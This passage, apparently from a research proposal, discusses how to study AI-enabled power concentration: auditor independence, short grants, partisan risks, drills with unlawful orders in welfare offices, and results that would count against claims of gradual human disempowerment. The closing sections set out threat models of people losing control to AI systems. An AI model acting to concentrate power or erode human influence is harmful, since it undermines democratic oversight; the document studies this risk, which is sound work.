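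Auditors of a frontier model would depend on the company for access, and perhaps for payment. Their contract should let them publish their results even if these embarrass the company, and an outsider should check that any redactions are made for security reasons. Foundations also have preferences that could affect research. Longview wants more computing power in democracies, so researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to report that the added computing power is making an elected government too powerful.

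Short grants are a problem for the benefits study. Indiana's lasting loss of Medicaid enrolment became clear only in data from six years after the system was introduced. Longview's grants typically cover 18 months at most, although it may renew them. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026, offered seed funding and help with setting up projects. This kind of funding could pay for designing the study, but a public research council would probably have to pay for the rest. There may also be too few researchers for many such projects, since 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration.

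The measures could easily become partisan. One party may see officials who can refuse orders as a protection against tyranny, while another sees them as bureaucrats defying the voters. Both can be right, since a caseworker who is free to block an illegal order may also block a lawful one she dislikes. The drill should therefore include a lawful but unpopular order, to test whether the AI system reduces obstruction of lawful orders as well as resistance to unlawful ones. The protesters in the unlawful order should be climate activists in half the drills and opponents of immigration in the other half. Longview excludes partisan proposals, but politicians could still misuse a neutral measure later. Researchers can make that harder by fixing their definitions before an election.

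### Results that would count against the programme

The benefits study could show that measuring power adds nothing to ordinary audits. Researchers would first predict next year's wrongful refusals in each office from past errors, workload and local poverty. They would then add the power measures, such as how many planted errors supervisors catch, and test both sets of predictions on offices they had set aside. If the power measures didn't improve the predictions, the agency would have no reason to collect them to prevent errors. With only 60 offices, the researchers would have to state in advance how large an improvement they could detect. This test wouldn't persuade someone who thinks losing control is itself the harm.

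The study could also show that the two fields have less in common than researchers hoped. It might find that offices where claimants lost most of their ability to appeal were no more likely than other offices to be ones where a few people could carry out an unlawful order. Discrimination and the danger of a coup would then look like separate problems that happen to involve the same software, though each measure might still be useful.

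The hardest claim to test is that small losses of control add up. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way they could: teams of people and AI might be faster or more capable than people working alone, and so outcompete them, even if the teams' work departs from human values. A growing share of important work would then reflect those distorted values. If customers and voters noticed the difference and went back to human work, the losses would stay local.

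Sienicki and Sienicki point out that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. Evidence that agencies regularly and easily return to human staff would therefore count against permanent disempowerment, even if each loss of influence was serious while it lasted.

The researchers should set a deadline, because otherwise a defender can always say that the losses haven't had time to accumulate. They might predict that once AI decides half of a country's benefit claims, its army, civil service or treasury will measurably need fewer people within ten years, compared with similar countries that use less AI. If that doesn't happen, they should stop presenting what happens in a welfare office as an early stage of losing control over the state.
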